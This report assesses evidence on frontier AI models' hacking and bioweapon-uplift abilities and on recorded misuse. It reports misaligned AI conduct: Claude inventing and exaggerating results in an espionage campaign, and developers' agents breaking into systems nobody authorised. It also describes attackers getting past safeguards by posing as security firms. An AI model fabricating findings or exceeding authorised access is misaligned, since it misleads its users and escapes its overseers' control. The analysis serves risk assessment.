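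Carlini and colleagues also measured how well Mythos Preview could exploit flaws. Anthropic's previous leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs code from web pages, but it had turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits in the same experiment. The test used known flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in its next version of Firefox, so it posed little danger to anyone with an up-to-date browser.

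A broader test covered roughly a thousand open-source projects, with one run on each of about 7,000 points where the software takes in data. The testers graded the worst crash in each run from tier 1, a basic crash, to tier 5, where the attacker takes full control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached tier 3 once and no higher. Mythos Preview reached tier 5 on ten separate targets, all fully patched. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but an attacker needs only one such flaw in software the victim uses.

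The model found a flaw in a program that keeps cloud customers separate from each other, but could not write a working exploit for it. Another flaw, in widely used video software, had gone unnoticed for 16 years, but Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit.

Anthropic says it has found thousands more serious flaws. When it announced the model, maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of all the flaws the model had found, and Anthropic withheld the details of the rest, so outsiders had to take most of the total on trust. Anthropic hired security professionals to review reports by hand. On 198 of these reports, they agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and came within one level of it in 98%. This is good evidence that the model does not merely produce false alarms, but it is weaker evidence about the thousands of other reports, because Anthropic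 sends the ones it considers most severe for review first.

Carlini and colleagues say that they "did not explicitly train" the model to have these abilities, and that the abilities arose from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If that is right, a rule against training models to hack would not have stopped Mythos Preview from gaining them. Any developer whose models become good enough at programming may unintentionally make them good at hacking too. The same improvements made the model better at repairing flaws, so it would be hard to remove its hacking ability without also weakening its ability to make repairs.

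### How large an advance it was

Anthropic chose its own targets in these experiments, so it is hard to tell how far Mythos Preview was ahead of other companies' models. Two academic benchmarks of known flaws appeared shortly afterwards, and *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, contains 41 repaired flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its own choice, on 21 of them. No other model on the scoreboard did this with the standard scaffold, and only one did it with a private scaffold, twice. ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws, but its main test gives the model only two hours and turns off some standard protections. Mythos Preview exploited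 the intended flaw in 157 cases, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran its own models on both benchmarks, though the Carnegie Mellon and Bugcrowd researchers checked its ExploitBench results and transcripts.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen benchmarks into a single index of hacking ability. On this index, Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The index mostly measures how well models write exploits, which is the area where Epoch AI thinks the advance was clear.

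It was much less sure about finding flaws. Serious flaws reported at 21 notable organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, after Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model. But those companies also received up to $100 million in free use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. The start-up AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. Mythos Preview also found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned.

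There is some evidence on the other side. The security firm XBOW had ten experts test Mythos Preview, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that it missed 42% fewer flaws than Opus 4.6. Recognising a flaw that somebody has already identified may also be much easier than finding it in an entire program. Mythos Preview was probably somewhat better than earlier models at finding flaws and far better at exploiting them. The improvement in exploiting flaws matters more for the danger of existing models, because it applies equally to N-days, which attackers do not have to find themselves.

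### Simulated attacks on networks

AISI's ranges test whether a model can put these skills together. "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which has seven steps according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. The model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on either range. It started with access to the network, faced no active defenders and was not penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm.

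AISI built a third range, "Zero Energy", to be much harder. The table gives the number of runs in which each model completed the whole attack.

| Range | Model | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, early version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, early version | none |
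| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Counting only complete attacks leaves out partial progress. In April, the early version of Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps of The Last Ones, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Ten runs is also a small sample. Two versions that each succeeded 45% of the time would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time, so the improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be luck. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI concluded that its picture of what the best models can do may change without a new release, because developers keep updating a model under the same name. A general halt would presumably stop most such updates.

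Zero Energy partly addresses the complaint that these networks were too easy. AISI spent five months building it with SpecterOps, an American security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. The fictional company does sensitive research on a separate part of its network, encrypts or signs its internal traffic, and runs automatic protection software on its machines. Nobody planted a route for the attacker to find. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, both Astra models still found their own way through in every completed run.

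Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours, 73 million tokens and $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. The models built their own tools, and formed and tested hypotheses about how the systems worked. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. That mistake is a reason to be cautious about relying on experts' sense of what the next model will be able to do.

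The range was easier than AISI intended, however. A misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems directly from their starting machine, though still without passwords, so the test largely skipped breaking in from outside. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' password protections for technical reasons, and no human security team was watching. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (The Jakarta Post, 2026) quotes AISI as calling the results "a floor, not a ceiling". That is reasonable for scaffolds and budgets but misleading about the starting position, which made the models look more capable than they might have from outside the network.

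### OpenAI's Critical rating

OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest danger rating for hacking, Critical. Under the Preparedness Framework, the policy OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs, a model is Critical if it can find flaws and write working zero-day exploits of every severity level in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

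On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first time it had rated any model Critical. It based the decision partly on work with human experts, during which Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. One attack took over a computer when its browser opened a file.

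Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, but Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that the benchmark supplies the flaw, the fix and debugging tools, and that the score combines five attempts at each flaw. OpenAI was worried that Astra might have seen the older flaws in training, so it built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the IT firm noze, puts the score on that set at 39%. The drop may be partly because Astra remembered the older flaws, but the newer ones may also be harder. The two scores may not measure the same thing either, because OpenAI describes its own set in terms of how often the model could run arbitrary code. Astra still did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new set, and it discovered two further zero-days during the test.

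The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested Astra and reached a more moderate conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes 226 challenges on real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system and a common browser, although the testers had disabled one of the browser's main protections. Neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

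This is hard to reconcile with the Critical rating, which refers to hardened targets in both of its conditions. The two companies may mean different things by "hardened". A browser with its normal protections is better defended than most software, but some targets are harder to break into. OpenAI's experts also chose a few systems to study in depth, whereas Irregular's average covers hundreds of tasks. Together, the results support the claim that Astra can break into many real systems, but they don't show that it could break into almost anything.

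### Restricted and public versions

The case for restriction depends on who can use these abilities. If only restricted models have them, it is a case for keeping existing controls, but if public models have them too, there would be reason to add new ones.

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 with safeguards. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested, so restricted models were not the only ones able to take over a weakly defended network. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* notes AISI's view that the gains were not limited to one family of models. However, Mythos Preview was clearly better at writing exploits than any model the public could use.

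By September, what a single model would do depended on who was using it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls GPT-6 Astra the most capable model the company has ever broadly deployed, and also reports its Critical rating. The public cannot easily get Astra's help with advanced hacking. According to Futurum's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the public version will not write even a demonstration exploit. OpenAI reserves such work for testers and, later, vetted defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already done something similar with GPT-5.6 Sol, partly because its ordinary models refused so many legitimate requests from security professionals.

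AISI switched off Astra's hacking safeguards before testing it on Zero Energy. The results therefore show what someone could do if they stole the model, had unrestricted access to it or got past every safeguard. An ordinary customer would find this much harder. On OpenAI's collection of jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and separate filters and monitoring catch some of the rest. Nobody can convert that 91.5% into a probability of stopping an attack, because an attacker may need dozens of answers and be refused at a crucial step, but can also rephrase a refused request and try again, at least until OpenAI closes the account.

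Models with open weights would remove this obstacle. Help Net Security quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, who expects open models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027. But AISI had warned that the narrowing gap it measured earlier did not show whether open models would repeat the recent jumps. For now, the owners of the models with the strongest hacking abilities can still control access to them.

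### Do the tests measure real risk?

Many security researchers think results like these are poor evidence of danger. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that a risk assessment has to consider what could go wrong, how often it would happen and how much damage it would do. Testing a model's ability identifies something that could go wrong and partly indicates how often. It doesn't show whether criminals would find the model useful in practice or what they could achieve with it.

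They gave phishing as an example, in which criminals send deceptive emails to steal passwords or money. Language models write such emails well, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing in 2023, after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Another monitoring group saw a sharp fall that year, which it attributed to the closure of a service that gave away free web addresses. The difficulty of writing the emails was probably never the main limit on phishing.

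Lukošiūtė and Swanda listed four reasons why attackers might adopt an AI tool, and newer results bear on all of them. One is lower cost. A successful run on Zero Energy cost $168, which covers only the tokens but is surely less than skilled human attackers would charge. Another is scale, since an attacker can easily run many copies of a model at once. The third is that the tool requires less expertise. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. Because they were engineers at an AI company, this is weak evidence about true beginners. The last reason is a better chance of evading defences, where the test results are less encouraging for attackers. In Irregular's evasion exercises, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 51%, even though Astra was much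 better at almost everything else.

The objection is therefore weaker than it was in 2025, when Lukošiūtė and Swanda studied models that answered hackers' questions with only moderate accuracy. A model that carries out most of an attack saves the attacker more work than one that drafts an email. But attackers still need a way into the network and a use for what they steal, and tests of ability cannot measure how often they will have both.

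Critics also point out that Anthropic and OpenAI profit from a reputation for powerful models, and that both ran many of the tests that support their most striking claims. Developers have some incentive not to overstate these abilities, though, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its protections. A better answer to the critics is that outsiders have found large gains too. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, and its ranges provide the clearest independent support for the view that the newest models can carry out an attack from beginning to end. Irregular and XBOW are less independent, because they depend on developers for early access. Some outside evidence, such as the disappointing results on curl, contradicts the companies' claims.

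AISI itself criticised the first two ranges for having undefended targets, and the criticism was fair. Zero Energy weakens that criticism but doesn't fully answer it, because the network was small and had no real users or cloud services, while most organisations now rely on the cloud. In a separate experiment on a real cloud system, AISI had a model look for ways an ordinary user could reach other people's data. It found a five-step route that AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed, and the search cost less than £150 in tokens. This is a single case, and the model started with a user's access, but nobody had designed the system as a test.

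Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports Haigh's view that Zero Energy may be more secure than many real company networks. He thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British organisations without help, but he says the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

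The critics' strongest point is detection, because none of these ranges had a person watching for intruders. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports Haigh's view that such attacks would be detectable, but that this helps only if defenders react in time. A competent team that watches its network around the clock would have hours to notice and cut off the intruder, but many smaller organisations have no such team. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median speed, an attack that began at six on a Friday evening would be over by half past nine the next morning.

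## Trials of help with biological and chemical weapons

Researchers can't ask volunteers to make a biological or chemical weapon, so they study substitutes, such as exam questions, written plans and laboratory work on harmless organisms. Existing models help beginners a great deal with written tasks, but the only large laboratory trial found no clear benefit. People's views of how dangerous existing models are in biology therefore depend largely on which kind of result they trust. Nearly all the published trials are about biology, so there is much less evidence on chemical weapons, even though the companies' danger ratings usually cover both.

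### How researchers measure uplift

The cheapest method is a test of expert knowledge. The Virology Capabilities Test, built by the non-profit SecureBio, consists of questions about what went wrong in an experiment and how to fix it. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on portions of it, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61% without human help. These scores measure a model's knowledge, but not whether a beginner would ask it the right questions or could carry out its advice.

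In a planning exercise, people write a plan or a laboratory procedure, some with a model and some with only the internet, and experts score the results. OpenAI tested GPT-4 this way in an early exercise with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. With the model, the biologists scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant. The think tank RAND also found no significant difference in a similar exercise. A plan can score well and still fail in the laboratory, and the experts have to guess whether it would work.

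A randomized laboratory trial comes closest to testing whether models help people make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without models, then compare how many in each group can do the laboratory work. Because assignment is random, any difference too large to be luck must come from the models. These trials are slow, and they still use harmless stand-ins for dangerous organisms.

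Researchers also need to decide how much help would be too much, because without a threshold a developer can describe the same small gain as reassuring or alarming. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) criticises earlier studies for lacking clear criteria. It proposes checking whether models give material help to people with minimal technical training, in scenarios with at least 100 casualties.

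### The laboratory trial of 2025

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind. Active Site, a research non-profit, ran it in Massachusetts between June and August 2025. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates and about half from biological subjects. It randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and 76 to use the internet alone. The developers' safety filters were off, so refusals should have hindered participants less than they would ordinary users.

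Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. They received safety training and a four-hour introduction to using AI, but no instruction in biology. They had to work out which procedures to follow and which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three of the five tasks formed the core sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group each one came from.

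Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for each task.

| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

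The last row shows the main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance. Four of the 77 people with models finished, compared with 5 of the 76 without. If one more person in the model group had finished, the rates would have been 6.5% and 6.6%, and if two more had, the model group's rate would have been higher. The trial therefore gives no reason to think that models made people worse at the work.

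The trial also gives only limited evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had assumed beforehand that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish. The groups were large enough to detect a difference of that size, but far fewer people finished than expected. Hong and colleagues calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise a success rate of 6.6% to about 12%. It had roughly a 75% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the rate to about 17%.

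The model group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it. They count against the very large effects that many people had feared. But the trial cannot rule out a doubling of the share who succeed, which would be a serious change if untrained people were trying to make a weapon.

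By a standard calculation, a trial would need more than 300 people in each group, about four times as many as Active Site had, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI multiplied the success rate on the core sequence by 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), and the success rate on a typical single task of this kind by 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62). The second estimate is the source of the "1.4 times" figure, which therefore does not describe the chance of finishing the whole sequence. Both estimates lean towards a benefit, even though fewer people in the AI group finished the sequence, because they draw on the individual tasks, where that group usually did better. But both intervals include 1, meaning no effect, and Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing that the main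 one had not shown a clear benefit. A modest benefit is still the most likely reading, but I think the data support no stronger conclusion.

The evidence that models helped with parts of the work is firmer. The model group successfully grew cells about six days earlier than the internet group and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the model group grew the cells successfully, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. That difference was statistically significant, but leaving out people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives.

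The results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports forecasts from biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% would finish without models and 27% with them. Virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. Experts' confidence that models transform a beginner's laboratory work is therefore weak evidence that they do.

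Some features of the trial made the work easier than a real attack would be. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, the virus was relatively simple to produce, and nobody had to combine the separate tasks into one project. But the work was also harder in some ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had only eight weeks. Many made little use of the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. OpenAI attempted such an estimate for its open-weight gpt-oss models.

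### Larger gains on written tasks

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested beginners on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Models of roughly the same generation as those in the laboratory trial raised their accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The published figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. On the Virology Capabilities Test, beginners scored 27.7% with models and 5.1% without, while experts without models scored 22.2%.

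Only ten people answered the written questions, each working sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47 did the long programming tasks. Some had used language models before, so they may have been better at it than most beginners. The effect was large enough that these weaknesses probably do not fully explain it, and other researchers have found something similar. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a UK AISI study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible procedure for recovering a virus.

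One reason for the contrast with the laboratory is that written tasks mostly require finding the right information. Zhang and colleagues found no benefit on one long virology problem, where beginners scored 53% with models and 58% without. All of them had received the scientific paper that the problem was based on. If a model helps mainly by finding and explaining knowledge, it should help less once people have the key source. The virology result is only suggestive, because part of the instructions was missing and some models refused to help. The laboratory participants had 156 hours to search for information, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single model.

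Mistakes can also do more damage in a laboratory than on a test, because a wrong ingredient can ruin weeks of work while a wrong answer loses one mark. Beginners often can't tell when a model's advice is wrong, even if an expert might notice. Hindustan Times quotes Joe Torres, who helped lead the trial, as saying the models would "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

Many people conclude from the trial instead that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing experiments and cannot easily get from text. If so, better models might not help beginners much. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) checks this explanation against the chat records and notebooks from the DNA task, where participants had to choose the right pieces and method before they did any practical work.

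Hong and colleagues counted 56 people in the model group who had requested the right pieces, but many of them had also requested wrong ones and then used those. According to Rodriguez and colleagues, only 29 people began their last attempt with a combination and a method that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, which is 41% of the 29 and 21% of the 56. Bad choices in planning therefore accounted for much of what had looked like poor laboratory skill.

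This is a good reason to doubt that tacit knowledge explains the whole result. The 41% may overstate practical skill, though, because the people who chose correctly may also have been the most able. The original data separately support this doubt, since more than half of the internet group grew human cells, a task biologists had expected to require a teacher. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so lack of experience provides poor security. Even so, most people in the trial failed despite having free use of a laboratory.

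Rodriguez and colleagues also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back. That makes a larger benefit plausible today, but answering old questions correctly doesn't show that experiments would succeed. Current models also still make design errors. In *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026), a test of planning complete DNA assembly work, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 30.6% overall. It had ten attempts at each of 50 procedures and failed every attempt on 14 of them. Most failures were near misses that an experienced biologist would catch, and they rarely came from missing basic knowledge. This suggests that the same model could be much more useful to an expert than to a beginner.

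### Novices, experts and states

CSIS illustrates this with a ladder and a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular person or group. The ladder is what they can use to reach it, including skill, money, equipment and materials. Each actor starts with some rungs in place, and a model adds others. The model's help matters only if it adds the rungs the actor was missing.

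A novice lacks nearly everything needed to make a biological or chemical weapon. A model can supply explanations and instructions, but it cannot supply a laboratory, materials or practice, or get a suspicious order past a company that screens requests for synthetic DNA. So a model could increase a novice's ability by a large percentage and still leave them far from able to cause harm.

A trained biologist may need much less help than a novice, perhaps only a technique from a neighbouring field or a way to fix an experiment that keeps failing. In OpenAI's GPT-4 exercise, experts gained more than students, though neither gain was clear. In a later Anthropic trial, described in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. They scored 0.64 out of 1 when they had a model and 0.37 when they had only the internet. The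 difference was statistically significant, although none of the plans was fully workable. The trial had only 33 participants and was again a test on paper.

No published laboratory trial seems to have measured how much models help experts. One of the organisers of the Active Site trial thinks such studies are essential but much harder to run (METR, 2026). Experts are harder to recruit than students, success is harder to define when the research is new, and the work needs closer oversight. The lack of these studies is a serious gap, because experts are probably the first people whom a model could enable to make a weapon. However, there are far fewer experts than novices, and presumably very few want to cause mass deaths.

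A state already has scientists, laboratories and money, so it would hardly need a chatbot to reproduce a known weapon, though a model might save it time or help it design something new. CSIS describes recent work in which researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 designs, and 16 worked. That took expert staff, DNA synthesis and extensive laboratory screening, which are within reach of a state but not a lone novice. States are also the least likely to need a company's permission to use its model. Restricting access to existing models therefore seems most useful against individuals and small groups with some training, but the laboratory evidence is weakest for them.

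### What the developers have concluded

As a precaution, OpenAI has rated its leading models High for biological and chemical risk since 2025. Under its policy, this roughly means that a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their protections that year because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training develop biological weapons. That possibility is a reasonable ground for safeguards, but it is a much weaker claim than that models have been seen giving such help.

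Anthropic has two thresholds, a lower one for help with known chemical and biological weapons and a higher one for help with novel and more destructive ones. It has found that its strongest 2026 models reach only the lower threshold, based partly on planning trials like the one with 33 biologists. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic's earlier trials with novices showed notable gains, which contributed to the stricter safeguards it adopted for Claude Opus 4 in 2025. They add that such studies had involved as few as 8 to 10 people. No expert plan was fully workable, which fits the judgement that the models haven't reached the higher threshold. This is not strong proof, since a more skilled or more patient team might correct the remaining errors.

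Outsiders have checked parts of this. UK AISI and Zhang and colleagues confirmed that models can greatly improve what non-experts write, and Active Site tested whether those gains carry over to practical work. But Zhang and colleagues and Active Site both used models from 2025. Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated its trial with experts, and the public has to rely on Anthropic's account of plans that the company cannot safely publish.

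Zhang and colleagues also report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past safeguards, and conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. That conclusion is too strong, because many of the questions resembled ordinary biology, which a well-designed filter should allow, and participants who mentioned no difficulty had not necessarily overcome strong safeguards. Still, the result shows that a model can provide a good deal of relevant knowledge without users having to circumvent its safeguards.

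No laboratory trial with 2026 models seems to have finished. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a newer model's results on the text-only part of the Virology Capabilities Test, but describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters what a repeat of the Active Site trial in 2026 would find. The median answer was that 7% of the group with models would finish, or five or six people in a group of 77. When asked to suppose that 25% finished with models and 5% without, the forecasters raised their median estimate of the chance that people would cause a major outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, from 0.3% to 0.7%. These are only opinions, but they suggest that even a fivefold gain in laboratory skill would raise the risk less than fivefold, because an attacker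 has other obstacles to overcome.

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR, and developers released four new leading models while it was running. As long as progress continues, the best evidence will be about models that companies have already replaced. After a halt, researchers could recruit several hundred people, include trained biologists, and test the strongest existing models without a new one appearing halfway through. A halt would therefore strengthen the case for a temporary restriction in biology, because a year or two of waiting could settle much of what is now in doubt.

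## Attacks and incidents recorded in real use

Real cases can show whether anyone outside the laboratory wants to do harm with a model and how far such a person would get, which tests and trials can't. Misuse should be kept separate from accidents, however. In some cases, people misused models that are available to the public. In others, a developer's own AI agents (models that act on a computer with little supervision) broke into systems that nobody had authorised them to enter. Misuse bears directly on who should have access to released models, while the agents' break-ins may be more relevant to how developers handle models inside their own companies.

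### A spy campaign and its imitators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it labels GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of successful break-ins.

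The group built a scaffold around Claude Code that split each attack into small jobs for copies of Claude. Its operators told the model they worked for legitimate security firms. They chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from scanning a network to breaking in. In one sequence, the model worked for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

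Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed and volume of the requests. This estimate measures labour saved and doesn't compare the results with what the group would have achieved without AI. A well-funded state group might have broken into the same organisations with its usual staff. Claude also exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, such as by claiming to have obtained passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check everything.

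The group did all this with a released model, despite its safeguards, and mostly ordinary open-source hacking tools. Other attackers could use the same method without waiting for a better model, and many soon did something similar. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that, among the operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, this way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A French-speaking activist, working alone with stolen access to Claude, targeted 42 political parties, media outlets and related organisations and broke into at least 14. Criminals linked to the ShinyHunters extortion group broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates had models search network equipment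 for unknown flaws around the clock, and collected more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month.

Anthropic says such campaigns would previously have needed teams of skilled people. That is plausible, but it is the company's judgement, not a measurement. Models also improved between the first campaign and the later ones, so nobody can tell how much of the spread came from better models and how much from attackers learning to use the models they already had. Only that learning would continue under a general halt.

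These cases also don't show how common misuse is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones. A separate Anthropic analysis draws on 832 accounts that the company banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on hacking. That total depends on how hard the company looked, and the accounts could belong to anyone from a spy agency to a curious student.

The hacking cases all involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its stronger Fable and Mythos models, and cites their stricter safeguards as a reason. The safeguards may well have helped, but attackers also had less time with these models, and few people could use Mythos Preview.

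### What Google and CrowdStrike counted

Anthropic can see only what people do with Claude, while Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, draws on misuse of Google's Gemini models, break-ins investigated by its Mandiant unit, and the group's own research. It reports the first zero-day exploit that Google believes attackers developed with AI. The exploit let an attacker who had a valid password skip the second login step of a popular administration tool. Criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but Google found it and warned the tool's maker. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' own mistakes probably also hindered their plan.

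This is the only known case, and the evidence for it is the style of the code, which contained textbook-like explanations and an invented severity score. Google has high confidence that a model helped, though it doesn't think the model was Gemini. A more careful criminal could have deleted the explanations, so there may be other cases that nobody has recognised.

Most of what Google saw was less dramatic. In its February report, Google Threat Intelligence Group said attackers had become more productive at reconnaissance, social engineering (tricking people into giving access) and malware development in late 2025. As of May, attackers still used models most often for research and troubleshooting, as ordinary users do. Google also found that propagandists had achieved no breakthrough by using Gemini.

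The most often quoted figure is an 89% rise in AI-enabled attacks, announced by the security company CrowdStrike (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* explains that the figure compares attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" in 2025 with those in 2024. The phrase describes the attackers, so it doesn't establish that AI made a difference to each attack. If CrowdStrike counts every attack by a group that uses AI, the figure could rise without any more attacks taking place. For example, if ten groups each carry out 100 attacks a year, and three use AI in the first year and six in the second, attacks by AI-enabled groups double from 300 to 600 while the total stays at 1,000.

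CrowdStrike sells protection against these attacks, so readers have reason to want the underlying counts and definitions. Its comparison also ended before Mythos Preview or GPT-6 Astra appeared, so it doesn't show how people use the strongest existing models.

CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* adds that most of the attacks in CrowdStrike's figure used existing techniques, which AI made faster and cheaper. Similarly, CrowdStrike's own researchers found that LameHug, Russian malware that queries a language model while it runs, was not meaningfully more effective than traditional malware.

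CSIS expects moderately skilled groups to gain the most, because they know enough to correct a model's mistakes but lack the staff for large operations. It cites a single operator who used Claude Code and ChatGPT to break into nine Mexican government agencies. Claude refused at first, but the operator began a live attack 40 minutes later.

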